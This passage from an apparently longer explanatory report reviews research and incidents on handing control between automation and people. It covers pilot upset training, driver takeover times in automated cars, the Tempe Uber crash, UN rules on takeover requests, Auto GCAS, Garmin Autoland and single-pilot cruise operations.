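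That experiment was designed mainly to compare two ways of starting the exercise. Half the pilots flew into each stall themselves, ignoring the warnings until it developed. The others began with the simulator paused at the moment they had to act. Some instructors feared that practice at ignoring warnings would make pilots slow to respond to real ones, but the results did not show this. The pilots who had flown into the stalls did report more time pressure when a later stall surprised them. They also seemed somewhat better at telling real stalls from false ones. Landman and colleagues recommend using both self-induced and surprise stalls.

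Evidence from real aircraft is more mixed. Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, gave student pilots ten hours of classes and ten hours on a desktop simulator. The students then faced four upsets in a light aircraft, keeping their eyes closed until the safety pilot told them to recover. In the first round of tests, the trained students did better than untrained ones on six of nine measures, such as how soon they adjusted the throttle. But they lost about as much height as the untrained students, and height loss is the measure that matters most near the ground.

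Rogers and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gawron, who put five groups of airline pilots through eight upsets in a specially modified Learjet. The groups differed in their experience of upset training and aerobatics, but she found no significant difference in their performance. In another study, pilots improved after training in the same Learjet. A follow-up survey of pilots trained in the Learjet found that most could not recall various details of what they had learned.

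Large claims for upset training need some caution. In AFM's *US Airline Owned FTO Highlights Significant Benefits from Implementing UPRT Since 2022* (2025), United Airlines' flying school reports that its cadets became more than 400 percent better at recognising and recovering from upsets. The school says a former NASA and FAA specialist validated the study. But beginners have much room to improve, and the figure does not measure how an airline pilot would respond years after the course.

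Simulators cannot reproduce the sustained forces of a real upset. If an instructor takes a simulator beyond the conditions it was built to represent, it may respond differently from the aircraft, and pilots may learn the wrong technique.

### Evidence-based training

Upset training deals with one type of emergency, while evidence-based training changes the whole refresher course. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual on it in 2013, partly because pilots kept practising the same fixed set of failures, many of them typical of early jets. In evidence-based training, airlines choose what pilots practise using data from accidents, incidents, routine flights and earlier training. Instructors watch a crew fly a realistic scenario, let the pilots practise demanding manoeuvres, then use further scenarios to work on the weaknesses they saw. They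 assess broad abilities such as decision-making and communication as well as flying.

Most large US airlines use a related approach, the Advanced Qualification Program, which the FAA established in 1991. It presents emergencies as part of a complete flight, often based on real events. Chandra and colleagues note that airlines struggle to build a large library of such scenarios. They need many because pilots talk to one another, and a scenario that everyone has heard about is no longer a surprise.

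Both approaches fit the finding that varied practice helps pilots in unfamiliar situations. Direct evidence is harder to find because airlines adopt a whole programme at once, and serious failures are too rare to compare crews before and after the change.

The FAA funded a plan for simulator trials of training for unexpected events, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022). It includes suggested scenarios, types of training and ways to score pilots, and it accompanied the research review by Hancock and colleagues. No results from such trials appear to have been published by late 2026.

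### Training or better design?

Training is often cheaper than redesigning an aircraft, and critics worry that it becomes an excuse for poor design. A manufacturer that can count on trained pilots to contain a failure has less reason to remove its cause. When a crew then responds badly, the obvious remedy is more training, which leaves the fault in the aircraft.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that specialists in their own field have treated people as unreliable machine parts and used training to make them fit the technology. They compare this to the Greek legend of Procrustes, who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed.

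They criticise Boeing for insisting that pilots needed no training for the MAX, which left pilots no chance to prepare for MCAS. They object to training and procedures mainly when these restrict people to a script, because real work never quite matches what designers imagined. In one of their examples, a new patient monitor worked only because anaesthetists reconfigured it before every operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

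Pilots will probably still need training however well aircraft are designed, because designers do not anticipate every failure. Chandra and colleagues cite an analysis of accidents that found aircraft malfunctions were significantly associated with types of failure that designers had not anticipated. They also cite a 2013 working group's warning that modern cockpit systems are so closely connected that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of failures and write a procedure for each.

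The two remedies suit different failures, and Boeing eventually used both on the MAX. When engineers know about a dangerous failure and can prevent it at reasonable cost, they should, because the evidence for training is too limited to justify leaving the failure in place. Au's pilots chose wrong checklists even when calmly facing a poster, and the best experiment on varied practice tested pilots on the same day they trained. For failures that nobody has foreseen, pilots need a good understanding of their aircraft and practice at working out what is wrong, which more memory items would not give them.

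## How much time do drivers need to take over from an automated car?

In simulators, most distracted drivers have their hands back on the wheel within about seven seconds of a warning, but they may need twice as long to check their mirrors and speed. When nothing seems urgent, a few take more than 20 seconds to respond. For this reason, UN rules for cars that let drivers look away normally require the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after it requests a takeover, and to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

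### Who has to be ready

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over on request. If a Level 4 car cannot continue, it reaches a minimal risk condition without a driver's help, for example by stopping at the roadside.

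Airline pilots train regularly for failures and fly with a colleague who watches the same instruments. Most drivers have never practised a takeover, and usually have nobody to point out what they miss. Drivers also tend to have less time. At 120 km/h, a car reaches a crashed vehicle 233 metres ahead in seven seconds, whereas a crew at cruising altitude often has minutes to respond. But the driver's task is usually simpler, because a car can stop and braking or steering is often enough.

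### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees rode along a motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and they did not need to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, a warning sounded and the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an accident in their lane. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit it, and half had seven. Another group drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

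| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration includes both braking and swerving, so a high figure means a harsh manoeuvre. Drivers who had been using the automation and had seven seconds manoeuvred about twice as harshly as manual drivers who had five, so the extra two seconds did not make up for having been disengaged from driving.

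Few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway some of those who didn't look could have hit a car in their blind spot. Three drivers given five seconds' warning either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The groups were small, with only 13 manual drivers in all, but the difference in harshness was large.

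### Taking over without a deadline

Many handovers are less urgent, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control with nothing in their way. Some took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when reading a newspaper than when monitoring the car.

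Eriksson and Stanton cautioned designers against using emergency experiments to set the warning time for routine handovers. A driver given only seven seconds may brake or swerve harshly, which makes sense when there is an obstacle ahead but endangers other road users when there is none.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the test on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. The median time to resume control was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.6 in the simulator, and the slowest was 15.4 seconds.

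The real road may have made drivers more alert, but there are other explanations. Drivers in the simulator had to press a touchscreen button to take over, while those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a lever. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training for insurance, and a safety driver sat beside them. In both tests, a request to take or give up control came every 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers had little time to lose track of the traffic. Drivers who have been reading for half an hour could well be slower.

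### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, measured from the warning or hazard to the driver's first intervention. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

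To find out what caused such differences, the researchers compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Condition | Compared with | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Visual warning only | Sound or vibration | 1.41 s |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
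| No takeover request | A takeover request | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 s |

The figures for visual warnings, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers were more cautious and took over sooner than they needed to.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so takeover time is partly a choice. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A fast response may only mean that the situation was dangerous, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers should not necessarily aim for a short takeover time.

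The average of 2.72 seconds is also a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. It leaves out drivers who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Many participants went through more than one takeover, and they were about a second faster the second time. Only five of the studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues said their results could not show how much time would be safe, because crashes may depend on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

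### Hands on the wheel

A driver can hold the wheel and press the brake without knowing what is in the next lane. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, measured when drivers reached each stage of a takeover. The researchers tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. While the car drove, some read newspaper articles on a tablet and others played Tetris, chosen because it is hard to stop playing.

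| Stage | Time by which 90% of highly distracted drivers had reached it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Most drivers therefore switched off the automation several seconds before the slower ones had checked their mirrors or speed. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 170 metres in five seconds. Even a glance in the mirror is only a rough sign that a driver understands the situation, since drivers can look without noticing much.

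These drivers checked their speed and mirrors up to five seconds later than people who had been driving by hand. Drivers who had only monitored the automation were also slower than manual drivers. This matters for Level 2 because its safety depends on such monitoring.

Drivers can take even longer to steer steadily. In a separate motorway simulation, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control properly after the automation switched off, and their steering did not settle for 35 to 40 seconds. Their steering was worse when the automation switched off because they were looking away than when it switched off at regular intervals.

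### How much warning should a car give?

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers had recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. From the studies with suitable figures, they calculated that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, leaving an average of 6 seconds to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre.

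The recommended warning times may still be too short. In eight of the 11 studies that the review lists, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, finding that seven seconds works better than four does not show that seven is enough.

Liang and colleagues argue against giving every driver the same amount of warning. They suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need in the current traffic, then add a buffer. If the warning comes very early, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. However, the prediction would have to work for the slowest drivers, and measures of what a driver is thinking are still at an early stage. Sensors can easily detect hands on the wheel, but this shows readiness to act more than understanding of the situation.

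Newer experiments have some of the same limits as older ones. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, a 2025 simulator study at Delft University of Technology, drivers received a seven-second warning after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving. That period of automated driving is long enough to distract someone with a memory task, but much shorter than most motorway journeys.

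### Takeovers on real roads

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid some of these problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems. They studied 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, and left out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

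In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation switched off. Many of these overrides had no takeover request to measure from. A response time measured from a warning would miss the period when the driver was watching and deciding whether to trust the car.

The researchers also looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

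The danger often peaks just after the driver takes control, so Wang and Zhou recommend that safety assessments continue past that point. A collision-avoidance system that stayed active during the seconds after the takeover could help. The timing of the peak does not mean that the drivers made things worse, because a car closing on another keeps getting nearer until the braking takes effect, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if left on.

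### The death in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the employee had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before acting, so the warning sounded with only 0.2 seconds left. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms.

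An alarm when the software first detected her might have saved her. The distracted drivers in the BMW simulator began braking about two seconds after a five-second warning. At the Uber car's speed of about 70 km/h, a driver who reacted that quickly could have stopped with around 40 metres to spare. But the software had not yet classified her as a hazard, and an alarm for every object it detected would soon have become useless.

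The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It blamed the operator's distraction, and also Uber's poor supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had originally put two people in each test car but cut this to one a few months before the crash. It went back to two when it resumed testing on public roads that December.

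### Autopilot crashes with time to spare

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found a similar pattern among ordinary drivers. In 2021 it began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. In the crashes with available video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average, far too late for a driver who was not already watching to take over.

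NHTSA later widened the investigation to 956 crashes. When it closed the case in April 2024, it reported 211 crashes in which a Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce the impact. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those it had been visible for at least 10.

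Manual drivers in the BMW simulator showed that five seconds is plenty for someone watching the road. But a Level 2 driver who has looked away may get no warning and run out of time before starting to take over. NHTSA's figures can't be used to work out how often Autopilot drivers fail to step in, because drivers who avoided a crash left no crash report. Still, the figures show that some drivers don't pay attention even when a hazard is visible and they are legally required to watch for it.

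Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the changes had worked, partly because crashes had continued.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. The car has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond. When the driver has to take back control, the car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request.

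| Time after transition demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Requests a takeover and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 s or later | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually without braking hard. It may start the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop in time if the driver never responds.

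Ten seconds would be enough for most of the distracted drivers tested by Kuehn and colleagues to switch off the automation, but some would not yet have checked their mirrors or speed. The rule is still much safer than switching the automation off after ten seconds, because the car keeps driving itself until somebody takes over or it stops. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and an obstacle can appear much closer than that. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or steer in an emergency without waiting for the driver.

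Stopping can also be dangerous, especially in a motorway lane. In October 2023, a driverless car run by the US company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. A minimal risk manoeuvre is safe only if the car's system can assess its surroundings well enough to determine where and when to stop.

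UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers Level 2 systems. Because the driver remains responsible throughout, the car has to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they aren't, but there is no ten-second transition. UN negotiators also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, including vehicles without a driver, which was due for a vote in June 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to make a documented case that their system is safe, undergo audits and report on the system's performance in use.

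### Hands off or eyes off?

Few cars on sale have allowed drivers to take their eyes off the road. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan in 2021, Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. These systems worked only on certain motorways and in limited conditions, and Drive Pilot worked only up to 95 km/h, even after Mercedes raised the limit in 2025. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of low demand and high costs.

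Mercedes has since put more emphasis on systems that the driver must supervise. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) describes a Level 2 system that can follow a whole navigation route, including junctions and traffic lights. Germany approved it under Regulation 171 in November 2026. According to *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia), the company also plans to launch hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph in the United States in spring 2027, though drivers will still have to watch the road.

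These supervised systems do more than Drive Pilot did, and at higher speeds, but they rely more on the driver. A Drive Pilot user had 10 seconds to return from another task, whereas a driver supervising a car at 85 mph (38 metres per second) may have to notice and correct a mistake without any warning.

### Advice from a distance

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but their operators employ remote staff to help in confusing situations. A car run by Waymo, the largest US operator, can send these staff a question, such as whether a road is closed. A staff member looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The car continues to steer and brake itself, and its software determines whether it can follow the suggestion safely.

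This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties of a sudden takeover, because a stationary car can wait for an answer. If images and commands take a total of half a second to travel over the network, a car moving at 50 km/h covers seven metres before a remote driver's response reaches it. The connection may slow down or fail. A remote driver sees only what the cameras show and cannot feel the car brake or skid. Above all, someone who has just received a call knows little about the traffic around the car. If they needed 12 to 15 seconds to find out, like the slower drivers in the German simulator, the car could travel about 200 metres in the meantime.

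Remote driving can work when the person drives from the start. Vay, a German company, delivers rental cars to customers this way. Its remote drivers still face network delay and a limited view, but they are already controlling the car and following the traffic.

Remote workers can give a car wrong advice. In January 2024, a Waymo car entered a junction on a red light after a remote worker mistakenly told it to proceed, and a moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car. The car should therefore check advice against what its sensors detect. The remote service also needs enough staff to answer promptly, because a car that stops to wait for advice may block traffic or an ambulance.

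## When is it safer for the system not to hand over control?

Some failures leave people too little time to respond, even with good training and a clear warning. Designers can then make the system recover automatically, limit the automation so that a late response still works, or keep the person partly in control so that they have less to catch up on. Automatic recovery is usually the safest choice when the system can detect the danger reliably and a mistaken activation would do little harm. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses for failures that are over within seconds, and their use in US fighter aircraft is now well documented.

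### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious. A hard turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's head to cause a blackout, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to any warning. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying into the ground under control accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities.

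The laboratory and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. The system uses a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity to predict a collision (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to AFRL, the F-35 version checks the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts the recovery at the last instant.

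To find that instant, the system has to keep calculating how much height a recovery would need. In a simplified, made-up example, a fighter is diving at 30 degrees at 800 feet per second (about 475 knots), so it loses 400 feet every second. It takes one second to roll upright, then pulls out at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

| Part of the recovery | Height needed |
|---|---|
| Rolling upright | 400 ft |
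| Pulling out of the dive | 665 ft |
| Safety margin | 100 ft |
| Total for an automatic recovery | 1,165 ft |
| Four seconds for a pilot to respond to a warning | 1,600 ft |
| Total if the pilot has to respond first | 2,765 ft |

The pull-out follows an arc. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, which leaves 4 g, or 129 feet per second squared, to bend the path upwards. The radius of the arc is the speed squared divided by that acceleration, or about 4,960 feet. Levelling out from a 30-degree dive loses height equal to 13.4 percent of the radius, which is 665 feet.

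Waiting until the last moment also helps the system avoid unwanted activations. In this example, a warning would have to sound at 2,765 feet to give the pilot four seconds to respond. A fighter pilot attacking a target might dive below that height intending to pull out at 2,000 feet, so the warning would often be a nuisance. An automatic recovery that waits until 1,165 feet would rarely interrupt a pilot who was about to pull out anyway. The U.S. Air Force required the system to be designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

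Pilots can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick, or they can help with it. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a training range in Nevada. The system activated at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

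Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. These counts can't be exact, because a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time without help. But an unconscious pilot alone in a diving aircraft would almost certainly have died. One of those saved was a foreign trainee (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

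The laboratory, a developer of Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the crashes it was designed for. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. But it depends on accurate position and terrain data. Pulling up could also put a fighter in the path of another aircraft, which is one reason to combine the system with automatic avoidance of other aircraft, as the Air Force has been trying to do.

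### Landing without a pilot

Many light aircraft have only one pilot, so if that pilot collapses, nobody can take over. Garmin's Autoland can start automatically if the pilot stops responding, or a passenger can start it by pressing a button. It takes control, selects an airport, updates air traffic control, and lands. The FAA first approved it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine.

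Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the cabin lost pressure rapidly and that the pilots put on oxygen masks and left Autoland engaged. The aircraft landed safely. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes Garmin's confirmation of the activation.

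Early reports gave a different account of the pilots' condition. A later update to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* says that the crew consciously decided to activate the system. But FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland passes first real-world test* says that it activated automatically and that the pilots, after some confusion, chose to monitor it because conditions were complex. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), doesn't make clear whether the crew or the system activated it. Most likely, the system activated itself and the pilots decided to leave it on.

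The landing was therefore not quite the emergency that Autoland was built for, since the two pilots were conscious and could have taken back control. Leaving Autoland on was still sensible, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, including people's judgement of their own condition, and the pilots could watch the approach and step in if it went wrong.

A single successful landing is weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail. But a passenger who can't fly has such poor alternatives that even a moderately reliable system would be worth using. A healthy pilot needs much stronger evidence before trusting it over their own flying.

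### Making a late response good enough

Instead of having automation complete the recovery, designers can limit its authority, meaning how far or how fast it can move the controls, so that a person can correct its mistakes. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column.

Suppose pilots can hold an aircraft level against up to 1.5 degrees of unwanted trim (an invented figure). At the original MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the trim would reach that limit in about 5.6 seconds. Slowing the rate to 0.05 degrees per second would give the pilots 30 seconds. Stopping the trim at 1.5 degrees would almost remove the time limit, although the pilots would eventually tire from holding the column.

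A limit on total movement is more dependable than a limit on speed, because people may take longer to notice a slow failure. In Beringer and Harris's simulator, pilots used up much or all of the extra time a slower roll gave them, though some delayed on purpose. The limit also has to apply across repeated activations, which the original limit on MCAS did not.

A limit also restricts the automation when it is right. If an aircraft needed 2.5 degrees of automatic trim to avoid a stall, a limit of 1.5 degrees would protect the pilots from false data but leave the function too weak to prevent the stall. The designers would then have to change the aircraft or make the automation reliable enough to have more authority.

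### How much should the person keep doing?

A person can also stay partly in control. A helicopter pilot using stability augmentation, for example, flies throughout and so does not have to resume flying when the system fails.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had volunteers choose routes in a simulated navigation task with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. The volunteers decided alone at the lowest level of automation, shared the decision with the system at intermediate levels, and left it to the system at the highest. When the system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had also understood the situation less well, and this loss was smaller when people kept more control. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working on the problem to passively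 watching.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues compared degrees of automation, which rise as a system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation clearly improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also made people less aware of the situation and worse at performing after the automation failed. These harms were most likely once a system moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The icing experiment described earlier fits this pattern, since wrong instructions harmed pilots' performance more than wrong information did.

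Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the finding in a 2020 paper in *Human Factors*. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant's control room and did not find the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. The objection is important because many earlier experiments used simplified tasks and people with little training. A professional crew has years of knowledge, and the automated function is only one of many things they are watching.

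Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the control-room work was not a proper test of the trade-off. Realistic studies can indeed easily miss a moderate effect, because professional crews are hard to recruit and differ a great deal. An experiment also has to include a failure that people can handle only by taking over the automated task, or it can't measure what they have lost.

The trade-off therefore seems real in simple tasks, but its size in professional work is uncertain. Experts can be affected too. In Casner and colleagues' realistic simulator, working airline pilots' minds wandered more with full automation than in raw data flying. Less automation does not always make a takeover safer, since the MAX crews were already flying by hand when MCAS activated. Partial control is most useful when the person has time to diagnose the problem and the right response depends on the diagnosis.

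The trade-off is also not a reason to reject a system like Auto GCAS, which acts only in the last second or two and leaves the rest of the flying to the pilot. The pilot gets just as much practice as before. The main risk is that pilots might fly less carefully because they expect the system to save them.

FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies the question to individual tasks instead of whole aircraft. It divides automation into four categories:

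| Category | Must the pilot supervise the automation? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive: helps the pilot do the task | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised: does the task under the pilot's supervision | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative: does the task alone, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous: does the task alone in all conditions | No | No |

Autonomous automation must handle every possible condition correctly, because nobody can step in. According to the same document, though, designers struggle to anticipate the conditions aircraft meet in real operations, and pilots have traditionally dealt with the unexpected ones. Removing the pilot's means of control is therefore easier to justify for a narrow, well-understood task than for flying in general. Autonomous control can sometimes simplify the pilot's job, and the FAA suggests it for some tasks as one way to reduce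 the number of modes. But the agency doesn't assume that more automation is always safer, as Head (2025) reported shortly before the framework came out.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly an airliner alone in cruise while the other sleeps. The autopilot would stay on, and the pilot at the controls would wake the other if a problem became too difficult. A sleeping pilot is neither monitoring nor controlling the aircraft, so the plan depends heavily on how quickly that pilot can return to duty.

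In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed for EASA the risks of one pilot flying the cruise alone while the other rests for two to two and a half hours. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. They concluded that a pilot who has just woken should not control the aircraft or take part in decisions. European guidance already has a similar rule for the naps that pilots may take today, which can last up to 45 minutes and must be followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

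The researchers doubted that pilots would follow a fixed waiting period in an emergency, and pilots in the simulator had trouble doing so. Letting pilots decide when they are ready would not solve this, because people tend to overestimate how well they have recovered. The pilot at the controls might therefore have to manage alone for half an hour or accept help from someone who is still impaired.

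Some emergencies leave less than a minute to respond. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues assumed that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent automatically, but the pilots would still need oxygen on the way down.

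*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator trial. Five crews began flying at six in the morning after sleeping less than four hours on average. For three crews, an airport closure cut the rest period short, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two finished the rest period as planned and had the fire 40 minutes afterwards.

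| Time from the start of the fire | Rest cut short | Rest completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the engine fire button | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Released the second extinguisher | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Cleared the fire warning | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

The first actions took about the same time in both groups, and the researchers did not consider it urgent to clear the warning. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague did both jobs. Sleep recordings were available for two of these crews. They showed that the pilots had slept for only 38 minutes on average, had woken from light sleep, and had been awake for nearly four minutes when the fire began. A pilot woken from deep sleep by the fire itself could do much worse. With only five crews, the trial could have missed even a large effect.

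The pilots who stayed awake had problems too. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. After the airport closed, one slowed his work to give his colleague time to wake up. The pilots could not use coffee or food to stay alert, as they normally would, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout. The results therefore can't show how much of the fatigue came from flying alone.

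A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In a separate simulator study for the project, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. If the lone pilot became ill, the aircraft would have to detect it. In the United Airlines simulator study mentioned earlier, the other crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice the captain's feigned incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match a human across the full range of signs of incapacitation.

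They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not show that the idea is dangerous, and the manufacturers had not given them details of some planned systems. But the manufacturers are asking to remove a proven safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) were similarly cautious in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, arguing that studies of today's long-haul crews can't predict how boredom and sleep would affect a pilot flying alone. Their paper is not fully independent support, because Simons also worked on the EASA project.

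### Where reduced crews stand in 2026

EASA has decided that new cockpit technology must first be shown to be beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. This order is sensible because a second pilot can compensate if the technology fails, and the flights still provide evidence of how well it works. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency doesn't expect to decide on new rules until the end of the decade.

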